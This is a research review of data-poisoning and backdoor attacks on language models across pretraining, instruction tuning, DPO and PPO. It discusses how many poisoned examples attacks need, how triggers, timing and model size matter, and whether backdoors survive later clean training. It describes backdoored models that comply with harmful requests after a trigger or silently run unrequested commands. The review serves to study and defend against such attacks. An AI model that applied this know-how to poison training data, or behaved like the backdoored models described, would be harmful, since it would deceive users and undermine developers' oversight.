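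The second algorithm selects pairs one by one, up to a set maximum number of flips. At each step it picks the pair whose shift points most nearly in the direction of the remaining gap to the target, then subtracts that shift from the gap. It is guaranteed to find the right pairs if the shifts point in sufficiently different directions. This guarantee is conservative, since on one artificial dataset it covered attacks with at most three flips, but the algorithm still found most of the right pairs well beyond that number.

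Both algorithms found the same seven label flips on 50 pairs from SHP, the collection of Reddit answers that Baumgärtner and colleagues used. The first took 0.69 seconds and the second took 0.00014 seconds. After retraining on the flipped labels, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target.

This experiment was easier than a real attack. The researchers first picked seven pairs at random and used the result of flipping them as the target, so they knew a solution existed and the algorithms only had to recover it. A real attacker starts with a goal, such as longer answers or a slant on one topic, and may find that no set of flips achieves it. The poison rate was also 14%, or seven flips among 50 pairs. The "policy" was a set of weights on fixed features from a small language model, and it could compare answers but not write them.

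The log-linear assumption also leaves out the main difficulty with real language models, which is that training a neural network changes its features along with its weights. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the model's current state, so it changes during training. The attacker could calculate the shifts at the target, but would need a separate gradient computation for each pair. Even if the flips cancelled the gradient there, training might settle somewhere else, because the loss of a neural network can have many points where the gradient is zero. The theory explains why some flips matter more than others, but it does not provide the minimum number of flips needed to attack a real chatbot.

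The fixed shifts can also help a defender, because their size is the same whichever answer the annotator marked as better. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, use this property to limit the influence of the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped.

### Why larger datasets can require more poison

The DPO loss in this theory is a sum over all pairs. If a dataset doubles in size and the new honest pairs resemble the old ones, the honest pairs' combined push away from the attacker's target doubles. The lower bound on the number of flips also doubles, apart from the effect of the penalty on large weights. An attacker who needed at least 60 flips among 10,000 pairs would need at least about 600 among 100,000.

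A related result applies to attackers who add new pairs instead of flipping existing ones. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of added pairs has to grow linearly with the size of the original dataset. Adding pairs gives an attacker more freedom, because the new answers can differ in the way the attacker wants, but the added pairs still have to outweigh the honest ones, which train the model in the opposite direction.

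These results concern an attacker who wants to replace the model's whole behaviour with a chosen target. The same formula suggests that an attacker who uses a rare trigger would not need more flips as honest pairs without the trigger are added. In a log-linear model, a feature that is present only when the prompt contains "for my desk" is zero in all of those pairs, so adding a million of them would not increase the honest data's effect on that feature's weight. This is consistent with the large gap that Pathmanathan and colleagues found between attacks with and without a trigger, although they used only one dataset size and did not test how the required number of pairs grows.

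### Pairs with correct rankings and altered images

Models that take both images and text can also learn from preference pairs, so an attacker can alter the images too. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) studied an attacker who contributes pairs in which the question, both answers and the ranking are correct, but the image contains small changes that people do not notice. One goal of the attack was to make the model misidentify one politician as another in unaltered photographs.

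As in the theory of label flips, the method looks for changes that make the gradient of a poisoned pair point towards the attacker's goal. Changing pixels gives the attacker much finer control than flipping a label, because pixels can vary almost continuously and a label has only two values. Jian and Yang report attack success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned. Their attacker has the model's initial weights, which is realistic if the developer starts from a public model but not if they train a private one. Checking the rankings would not reveal this kind of poison, since every ranking is correct.

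## Poison at several stages, and what later clean training removes

Most of the attacks described so far poison one stage of training, but a model usually goes through several. Later stages can weaken a backdoor planted earlier, or strengthen it if their data is also poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues tested both possibilities by following one backdoor from instruction tuning through DPO and PPO.

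### One backdoor through the whole sequence

The researchers used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They tried to make the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse when the prompt contained a trigger, an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. To poison the instruction data, they added this sentence to some of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal and replaced each refusal with a compliant answer. To poison the preference data, they added the same sentence to prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and flipped the labels. They gave the trained models 250 new requests and checked by hand how many answers complied.

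A poison rate of 2% is 90 of the refusal examples but about 850 preference pairs.

With 90 poisoned instruction examples, the attack success rate was above 90% right after instruction tuning, and the models almost never complied without the trigger. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in all four models, even though the clean preference data never contained the trigger.

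With only the preference data poisoned, the smallest Qwen model reached 100% under DPO at a poison rate of 2%, and less at lower rates. Under PPO, a rate of 5% had almost no effect. Poisoning both the instruction and preference data succeeded under DPO in every model and under PPO in all but the smallest.

### How two weak doses add up

A simplified calculation shows how two doses can succeed together when each fails alone. Suppose the log-odds of compliance are the model's general tendency to comply plus the effect of the trigger. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. The numbers in this table are invented.

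| Training | General tendency | Effect of the trigger | Sum | Compliance with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned SFT only | −4 | +6 | +2 | 88% |
| Poisoned SFT, then clean preferences | −12 | +6 | −6 | 0.2% |
| Clean SFT, then poisoned preferences | −12 | +8 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Poison at both stages | −12 | +14 | +2 | 88% |

Clean preference training makes the model much less willing to comply with anything, which hides the trigger's effect without reducing it. Poisoned preferences alone are also too weak to overcome the refusals. The two effects add up in the log-odds, but a tester who counts compliant answers sees each one fail alone and then a sudden success when they are combined.

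Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because the poison in either stage looks harmless when that stage is tested alone. They also compared ways of dividing the poison between instruction tuning and DPO in the smallest Qwen model. The counts below are approximate.

| SFT poison | DPO poison | Sum of the two rates | Poison examples in total | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
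| 4% (180 examples) | None | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (210 pairs) | 2.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 1.5% | 450 | 100% |
| None | 1.5% (640) | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (850) | 2% | 850 | 100% |

The paper treats the third and fourth rows as equal budgets and concludes that splitting the poison works better. The advantage is larger than the paper claims, because the split attack used about 30% fewer poison examples. But the second row, which the paper describes as a larger budget that did worse, was a smaller budget in absolute numbers. Adding percentages of 4,500 examples to percentages of 42,500 pairs gives a total with no clear meaning.

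The third and last rows show that adding about 22 poisoned instruction examples halved the number of preference pairs the attacker needed for complete success, from 850 to 425. Those examples did nothing by themselves. If a developer removed them, the DPO attack could still succeed completely with 850 poisoned pairs.

### Why PPO needs both

The instruction poison also gives PPO compliant answers to reinforce. PPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes, and a model trained on thousands of refusals rarely writes a compliant one. After training on 90 poisoned instruction examples, the model complies with most prompts that contain the trigger, so the corrupted reward model can reward compliance from the start. Without the corrupted reward model, PPO trains the model towards refusal and the backdoor fades.

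The evidence for this is somewhat muddled. Sanderson and colleagues attribute their full grid of PPO success rates, in which the combined attack largely succeeds, to the smallest Qwen model. Elsewhere they contradict this by reporting that the same model resisted the combined attack entirely, even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. If the grid comes from another model, results from the smallest Qwen are little evidence about the effect of poisoning only the reward model, since no attack worked on that Qwen model under PPO.

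The Llama-3 results provide clearer support. When a reward model trained on clean data scored Llama-3's answers, the scores with and without the trigger differed only if the researchers had poisoned both stages. With 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, about 22 poisoned instruction examples were enough for a clear difference. Adding more instruction poison also lowered the clean reward model's scores for triggered answers, even where the attack success rate barely changed.

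PPO's greater resistance may also be partly due to the training settings. The researchers used a $\beta$ of 0.3 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. They trained all the model's weights in DPO but only a small set of added weights in PPO, though they raised the learning rate to compensate.

### Different attackers and an extra stage

All of these attacks use the same trigger at both stages, which suits a single attacker who can reach both datasets. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers, unaware of each other, who choose different triggers. They poisoned 1% of Llama-3's refusal examples with one trigger and 1% of its DPO pairs with the other, then scored the answers with the clean reward model. A lower score means a more harmful answer.

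| Trigger in the prompt | Average reward after DPO |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.14 |
| The instruction-data attacker's | 0.44 |
| The preference-data attacker's | −5.23 |
| Both | About the same as the preference-data attacker's alone |

The second attacker succeeded, but the first gained little. Neither trigger had much effect under PPO with 3% of the preference pairs poisoned. The paper warns about multiple attackers, but these results suggest that attackers acting independently help each other very little unless they happen to choose the same trigger.

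However, if a developer uses one preference dataset for both stages, as Rando and Tramèr did, the dataset's publisher has two chances to plant the same trigger.

In the last experiment, Llama-3 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen went through instruction tuning, DPO and then PPO, with 5% of the reward model's training pairs poisoned. When the instruction data was poisoned and DPO was clean, the poisoned reward model did not restore the backdoor. When the DPO data was poisoned instead, the backdoor lasted through PPO. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. These results are reward scores only, so they do not show how often the models complied.

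### Whether the backdoor is still there

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor but does not eliminate it. Their main evidence is that the attack success rate rises sharply when they poison the preference data of a model that already has the backdoor. But in those runs the poisoned preference training replaced the clean training instead of following it, so the result supports only the weaker claim that earlier poison makes later poison more effective.

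The three-stage experiment comes closer to testing the stronger claim, and the backdoor did not return in it. This doesn't prove that DPO had erased the backdoor, which could remain in the weights but produce compliant answers too rarely for PPO to reinforce it. In the invented example, a model with the hidden backdoor complies with about 1 in 400 triggered prompts, so one PPO pass over 2,130 such prompts would produce only about five compliant answers.

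Counting compliant answers cannot settle the question, because chances of 0.2% and 0.0006% could both produce none in 250 tests. A better experiment would train one model on poisoned instruction data and another on clean instruction data, give both the same clean preference training, and measure the probability each assigns to a compliant answer when the trigger is present. Another would then train both on the same small amount of new poisoned data and test whether the previously poisoned model learns the behaviour faster.

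Other research makes the claim plausible. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined how DPO stopped GPT-2 from producing toxic text. The parts of the network that promote toxic text remained, but training had added an offset that bypassed them. The researchers could reverse this and make the model toxic again. However, GPT-2 had learned to produce toxic text in ordinary pretraining, and a backdoor planted with 90 examples might be easier to overwrite.

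In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to give a wrong answer to exam questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to it. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions with such hints and correct answers, and finally on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table shows how often a hint changed a right answer into the suggested wrong one.

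| Stage | GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After planting the behaviour | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After corrective instruction tuning | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After unrelated training | 11.1% | 4.5% |

The behaviour partly returned in GPT-OSS, although the last stage contained nothing about hints. Unrelated training may weaken the habit that was hiding the trigger's effect. But GPT-OSS followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time before it was poisoned, so the rise to 11.1% could instead be a partial return to that original tendency. In Qwen3 the change was negligible.

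He and colleagues also retrained the corrected GPT-OSS on 2,000 examples of the planted behaviour. It then followed the hints 35.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the original model after training on a set of the same size. A dormant backdoor should make relearning easier, but here relearning seems to have been harder, though the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways. The corrective examples contained the hints themselves, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't target it so directly.

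The kind of corrective training affected how long the correction lasted. He and colleagues developed a reinforcement-learning method that starts from half-finished bad answers and rewards the model for recovering. GPT-OSS trained this way followed the hints 2.0% of the time before the unrelated training and 4.1% after it.

### Two conflicts with Rando and Tramèr

In Sanderson and colleagues' study, instruction poison alone produced a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of new requests. Rando and Tramèr used far more instruction poison, but found that on its own it did not produce a backdoor that generalised to new prompts and subjects. The two studies differ in several ways.

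| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model tested with SFT alone | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-3 and Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion |
| Poisoned answers | The worse of two existing answers | A compliant answer in place of a refusal |
| Poisoned instruction examples | About 2,130 and 4,250 | 90 |
| Trigger | The word "SUDO" | An ordinary sentence |
| Test prompts | 224 from HH-RLHF | 250 from the source of the refusals |
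| Measure | Average reward | Share of compliant answers, and reward |

The poisoned answers probably explain most of the difference. In HH-RLHF the worse answer is often only slightly worse, and in one pair that Sanderson and colleagues print, neither answer complies with the request. Flipping such a pair teaches the model almost nothing about what the trigger means. But each of Sanderson and colleagues' 90 poisoned examples shows full compliance where thousands of similar examples show a refusal. Their test requests also came from the same collection as the poisoned ones, which made generalisation easier. The trigger is a less likely explanation, since Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned seven very different triggers about equally well.

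The second conflict is over whether poisoning the preference data alone is enough. Sanderson and colleagues found that an attack on PPO needs poison in both stages. Rando and Tramèr's success at a poisoning rate of 5% is consistent with this finding, because their main experiments poisoned both stages. Rando and Tramèr also claim that the attack works with clean instruction data, which conflicts with the finding, but they give no figures for that claim.

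Both claims could be true if the models complied with harmful requests at different rates before PPO. Sanderson and colleagues' instruction data included 4,500 explicit refusals, and without the trigger, a model trained on it almost never complied. Rando and Tramèr's instruction data came from HH-RLHF, where the preferred answer to a harmful request is not always a clear refusal. Their model may have complied often enough for PPO to find and reinforce those answers without poisoned instruction data. Testing this would require running the same reward-model attack on models trained with and without the refusals.

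### Backdoors that outlast later training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the triggered behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* models persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), reports that one of the planted behaviours was writing insecure code, which remained after PPO with rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless. In one configuration it became slightly more common, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be due to chance or to the model's improved ability.

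Those results appear to contradict the near-zero rates that Sanderson and colleagues found after clean preference training. More recent experiments suggest that the outcome depends largely on whether the later training teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether later clean training removes their attack, which works through reasoning traces. They trained a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 56% after one pass through the data and to 51% after two. With only 100 test questions, the first four-point fall could easily be chance. The second pass also lowered the model's score on MATH-500 from 61.8% to 51.2%, so part of the later decline may reflect a general loss of ability. In their 14-billion-parameter model, further instruction tuning on clean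 reasoning data barely changed the success rate, which went from 81% to 80%.

Poison from pretraining can last even longer. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that three of four attacks measurably survived clean instruction tuning and DPO when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar result at the same poison rate for models that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison taught these models to run a command of the attacker's choice when certain file names appeared.

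In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after clean instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Clean instruction tuning raised the rate, which had been low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a model that produced it in only 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about the same. The final rate also depended on the trigger and the model's size. It was 10.5% with a string of rare characters as the trigger, and 13.1% with file names as the trigger in a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

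Like Sanderson and colleagues, Hu and colleagues used the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF for DPO. Those pairs train a model to refuse harmful requests, which works directly against a backdoor that switches refusals off. But they contain little that would discourage a model from running a command when a file name appears.

Zhan and colleagues further trained backdoored models on clean software-engineering tasks. In their setup, the attacker supplies the model itself, but the later training is comparable. Each figure is the percentage of 100 test cases in which the model carried out the planted action.

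| Model size | Before clean training | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Reinforcement learning can discourage only what the model does during training, and without the trigger these models never carried out the planted action in testing, so there was nothing to penalise. PPO did suppress a backdoor without seeing its trigger in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, but there the reward favoured refusal on every prompt.

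Safety training would therefore be less likely to undo an attack that makes a chatbot recommend the Larkwell pen than one that makes it stop refusing requests. Recommending a pen is harmless, so neither refusal examples nor harmlessness rankings would train the model against it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly with a brand planted through ordinary instruction data.

Some backdoors are much more fragile. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the researchers planted backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 or 180 triggered examples among 10,000, then continued training on examples of safe behaviour. Between 50 and 100 of these safe examples greatly weakened the backdoors but did not remove them completely. In a separate test on Pythia, a family of small open models, the same kind of training reduced the success rate of pretraining poison almost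 to zero, whether or not the models had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning. Pretraining poison therefore nearly disappeared in one study but survived three rounds of clean training in another. No experiment has yet explained the difference by varying the planted behaviour and the later training separately.

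## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Papers on poisoning usually report a poison rate, which suggests that a developer could weaken an attack by collecting more clean data. If an attack needs 2% of the data, 100 poison examples are enough in a dataset of 5,000, but the attacker would need 10,000 in a dataset of 500,000. If success depends on the poison count, 100 examples are enough in both. Most experiments don't show whether the rate or the count matters, because they use one dataset, in which the two rise together.

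### 250 documents in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues varied the amount of clean data to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

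The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 means the text is noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were too few for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

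The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset any dilution of the poisoned examples by the extra text. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. The result held, but this test covered only a fourfold range of data.

Clean text dilutes a trigger very little, possibly because it doesn't contain the trigger. In the linear classifier that Wan and colleagues analysed, text without the trigger doesn't change the trigger's weight. In a neural network, many patterns share the same weights, so clean text can gradually disturb what the model has learned about the trigger, but it never trains the model to respond to the trigger in the opposite way.

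Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poison examples the model had seen. Models needed more poison examples when many fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

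### A hundredfold range of clean data in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to an attack on instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when the request ended with three invented words. They mixed the poison examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, trained for a single pass, and ran each combination five times. The attack success rate (ASR) depended almost entirely on the poison count. For a dataset of $n$ examples with $k$ poison examples, they fitted the formula

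$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Solving for the count that gives a success rate of 80% produces

$$k = \frac{\ln\ln n - \ln\ln(0.86/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

The fitted formula puts the number of poison examples needed at about 30 in a dataset of 1,000, 32 in 10,000 and 34 in 100,000. The count rises slightly while the share of the dataset falls from 3% to 0.03%. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data as well. This one can never predict a compliance rate above 86%, although one of their models complied with 96% of harmful requests after training on 100 poison examples, so it is better read as a summary of the trend than as a law.

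The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Poisoning it took more examples than poisoning Llama, but the amount of clean data again made little difference. In a harmless version of the attack, the trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. For most poison counts, the researchers trained on the largest dataset only once.

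The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, mattered much more. Reducing it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only if the training settings stay the same.

The kind of clean data matters too. The experiments on harmful requests always used as many clean refusals as poison examples, so only unrelated data grew a hundredfold. A developer who collected more data might also add refusals, but Sanderson and colleagues provide some evidence that this would not help much, since their 90 poison examples succeeded against about 4,400 refusals. Neither study tested clean examples containing the trigger, which would teach the model to ignore it.

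### Where the poison falls in the training order

In those experiments the researchers shuffled the poisoned examples into the clean data. They also tried putting all of them, together with the matching refusals, at the start or the end of Llama's fine-tuning. Shuffling worked best. Putting the poison at the end worked about as well with at least 100 poisoned examples, but not with 20. It took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000, so the amount of clean data did matter here. The researchers have no good explanation, but suspect that training on the clean data first made the backdoor harder to learn.

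The paper is inconsistent about whether poison at the start of training works. According to the text, 20 examples are enough, but according to a figure caption, such poison is mostly ineffective. The paper shows more clearly that a backdoor planted early fades. After training on 100,000 further clean examples, the success rate was close to zero however much poison the model had been trained on.

This is compatible with the finding that 100,000 clean examples make little difference, because the timing is different. If an attacker's 50 poison examples are spread evenly through 100,000 clean ones, the model trains on one about every 2,000 examples and has little time to forget. If all 50 come first, the rest of the training is clean and the model has more time to forget. Clean examples that directly oppose the behaviour, like the 50 to 100 that weakened the backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo, weaken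 it much faster than unrelated ones.

Many developers gradually lower the learning rate during training. When Souly and colleagues did this, poisoned examples placed at the end of training stopped working because the updates had become too small, but examples shuffled throughout the data still worked. An attacker who contributes to a dataset usually cannot choose the order of the examples, but developers normally shuffle the data, which suits the attacker best.

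### Behaviours that take more poison

Writing gibberish, switching language and complying with a request are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues note that complex ones might require more data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in its instructions falls in 2026, the model also runs a command that nobody requested, without mentioning it. The attacker in their scenario trains and publishes the model, but they also measured how much poisoned data the behaviour requires.

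One study trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poison examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as working if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples produced a working backdoor, even when almost half of the data was poison. Working backdoors became common at about 1,000 poison examples. These results also suggest that the number of poison examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and four runs with the same data but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

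Clean data also helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 working backdoors trained with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 ran the command on at most 2% of prompts that lacked the trigger. When poison outnumbered clean data, only 7 of 27 did.

The trigger may be part of the difficulty. Every example contained a date, so the model had to learn that one year was different from the others, which is subtler than noticing a strange phrase. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) also used the year as a trigger, to make models write insecure code. With up to 100 poisoned examples among 5,000, most of the OpenAI models tested did not learn the behaviour, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately well. But some unusual triggers need few poisoned examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the prompt as a trigger and reached an average success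 rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples.

### The main studies side by side

The table includes estimates where a paper gives only the rate or the count. Sizes are approximate.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Stage | Dataset | Poison rate | Poison count | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% of tokens | 250 documents | Perplexity rises by over 200 |
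| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | SFT | 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.05% to 9% | 50 to 90 | ASR above 80% |
| Wan and colleagues | "Positive" verdict after a trigger | SFT | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 92.8% misclassified |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed verdict after a changed instruction | SFT | 3,200 to 7,700 | 1% | 32 to 77 | ASR of 95.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative answers about Joe Biden | SFT | 52,000 | 0.1% | 52 | 40% of answers negative |
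| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance after a trigger | SFT | 24,500 | 0.37% | 90 | ASR above 90% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Extra command in a given year | SFT | 1,800 to 4,200 | 24% to 56% | 1,000 | ASR of 90% becomes common |
| Rando and Tramèr | Compliance after a trigger | Reward model | 42,500 pairs | 0.5% | 212 | Accuracy of 42.5% with the trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr | Compliance after a trigger | PPO | 42,500 pairs | 5% | 2,130 | Backdoor appears |
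| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Compliance after a trigger | DPO | 42,500 pairs | 0.5%, chosen by margin | 212 | Backdoor in all three models |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | PPO | 330,000 pairs | 5% | 16,500 | Answers 36% longer |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | One chosen answer | Reinforcement learning | 30,000 pairs | 1% | 300 | Model gives it 93% of the time |

The outcomes in different rows aren't comparable. Misclassifying a review takes only one wrong word, while slanting an answer about Joe Biden takes a plausible paragraph. At the poison rate where the reward model's accuracy was 42.5%, the language model did not acquire a backdoor.

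The same number of poisoned examples can involve different amounts of training. Wan and colleagues trained for ten passes, so 100 poisoned examples amounted to 1,000 exposures, whereas Souly and colleagues used a single pass. Excluding *SilentCall*, the counts for instruction tuning range from 32 to 100, while the rates range from 0.05% to 9%. These ranges fit the idea that an attack needs a nearly constant number of examples, but the evidence is weak because researchers tend to test similar numbers and no two of these papers searched for the minimum in the same way.

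### Whether preference attacks need more poison in larger datasets

The theory of preference poisoning appears to contradict the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size. In the simplified DPO model of Yang and colleagues, the minimum number of label flips grows in proportion to the dataset if the new honest pairs resemble the old ones. They also cite a proof that the same is true of poisoned pairs that an attacker adds, but the cited paper proves a weaker result.

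Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived an upper bound that grows in proportion to the number of clean pairs. An upper bound gives a number of added pairs that is always enough, but it doesn't rule out success with fewer. Their lower bound for DPO is

$$\hat{n} \ge 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\left(d-\sqrt{\epsilon}\right)^2 \right\rceil - \bar{n}$$

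Here $\hat{n}$ is the number of pairs the attacker adds, $\bar{n}$ is the number of clean pairs, and $d$ is the distance between the target model's weights and the reference model's. The constant $\epsilon$ is the error the attacker accepts, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights, and $\xi$ is about 0.28. If $\lambda$ is 1, $d$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the first term is 360. The attacker then needs at least 260 pairs if there are 100 clean ones. With 1,000 clean pairs, the bound is negative and sets no useful minimum. The bound therefore cannot show that larger datasets require more poison.

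The argument about label flips appears to conflict with the experiments because it concerns an attacker who wants to change the whole model, not one who uses a rare trigger.

A small invented model can test whether this difference is enough. Suppose $n$ honest pairs all prefer a brief answer to a long one. The weight $a$ measures the preference for brevity on every prompt, and the weight $b$ is added to it only when the prompt contains "for my desk". The attacker adds $k$ pairs that contain the phrase and prefer the long answer. With a penalty on large weights, the loss is

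$$L = n\log(1+e^{-a}) + k\log(1+e^{a+b}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2)$$

The attack succeeds if training makes $a+b$ negative. Setting both derivatives to zero at the boundary, where $a+b=0$, gives $k=2a$ and $n=2a(1+e^{a})$. Because $n$ grows exponentially with $a$, the required poison count $k$ grows only roughly as $\log n$. To make the long answer win on every prompt, the attacker has to make $a$ itself negative, which takes more added pairs than honest ones.

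| Honest pairs | Added pairs needed to reverse the preference everywhere | Added pairs needed to reverse it only after the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 100,001 | 18 |

With the same loss function, the number of poison pairs needed can therefore either grow in proportion to the dataset or stay nearly constant, depending on the attacker's goal. The table covers the case where no honest pair contains the phrase. If $m$ further honest pairs contain it, the attacker needs $m$ more poison pairs to outweigh them. If a phrase or topic appears in a fixed share of the data, the number of poison pairs needed would again grow in proportion to the dataset. The number should therefore stay constant for rare triggers but not for a common word such as "How".

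Evidence from real preference data is limited. Rando and Tramèr varied the number of passes through the data, not the amount of clean data, when they inferred that the poison rate matters more under PPO. Nobody appears to have repeated Souly and colleagues' experiment with preference pairs.

### Larger and smaller models

Larger models might be easier to poison because they learn from fewer examples. Wan and colleagues found this when they taught models to treat "James Bond" as positive. With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many inputs as the 770-million-parameter one. The 11-billion-parameter model did about the same as the 3-billion one, whose misclassification rate was already close to the maximum. But when Wan and colleagues tried to break the models' answers on arbitrary tasks, scores fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and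 by 25.0 in the largest.

Other early results on model size were also mixed. AutoPoison planted a brand name more effectively in larger OPT models. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in either the reward model or PPO. In *POISONBENCH*, larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen families and less vulnerable in Llama 2.

Bowen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, with up to 100 poison examples, for five passes. They scored how much of the planted behaviour each model had learned and estimated how the score changed with model size, allowing for differences between families and poison rates.

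| Planted behaviour | Change in score per unit of log model size | $p$-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.063 | 0.001 |
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | +0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in a given year | +0.024 | 0.129 |

A model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on the first behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the logarithm is natural. The result for insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, could be due to chance. The trend was reversed in Gemma 2, whose larger versions learned less of the first two behaviours. Without Gemma 2, the trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours, but leaving out an exception makes any trend look stronger. The researchers suggest that Gemma 2's larger versions may be unusually robust, or its smallest one unusually vulnerable.

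More recent work has not settled the question. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked across a range of model sizes, but their larger models were also trained on more clean data. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors planted during pretraining survived later clean training much better in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters than in one with 0.6 billion. They suggest that larger models retain rare associations better.

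*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a triggerless attack that made models favour one of two entities. Before instruction tuning, the effect was roughly the same at every model size. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Larger models may retain a rare trigger better but also adapt more readily to clean data that affects their ordinary answers. This would explain both results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

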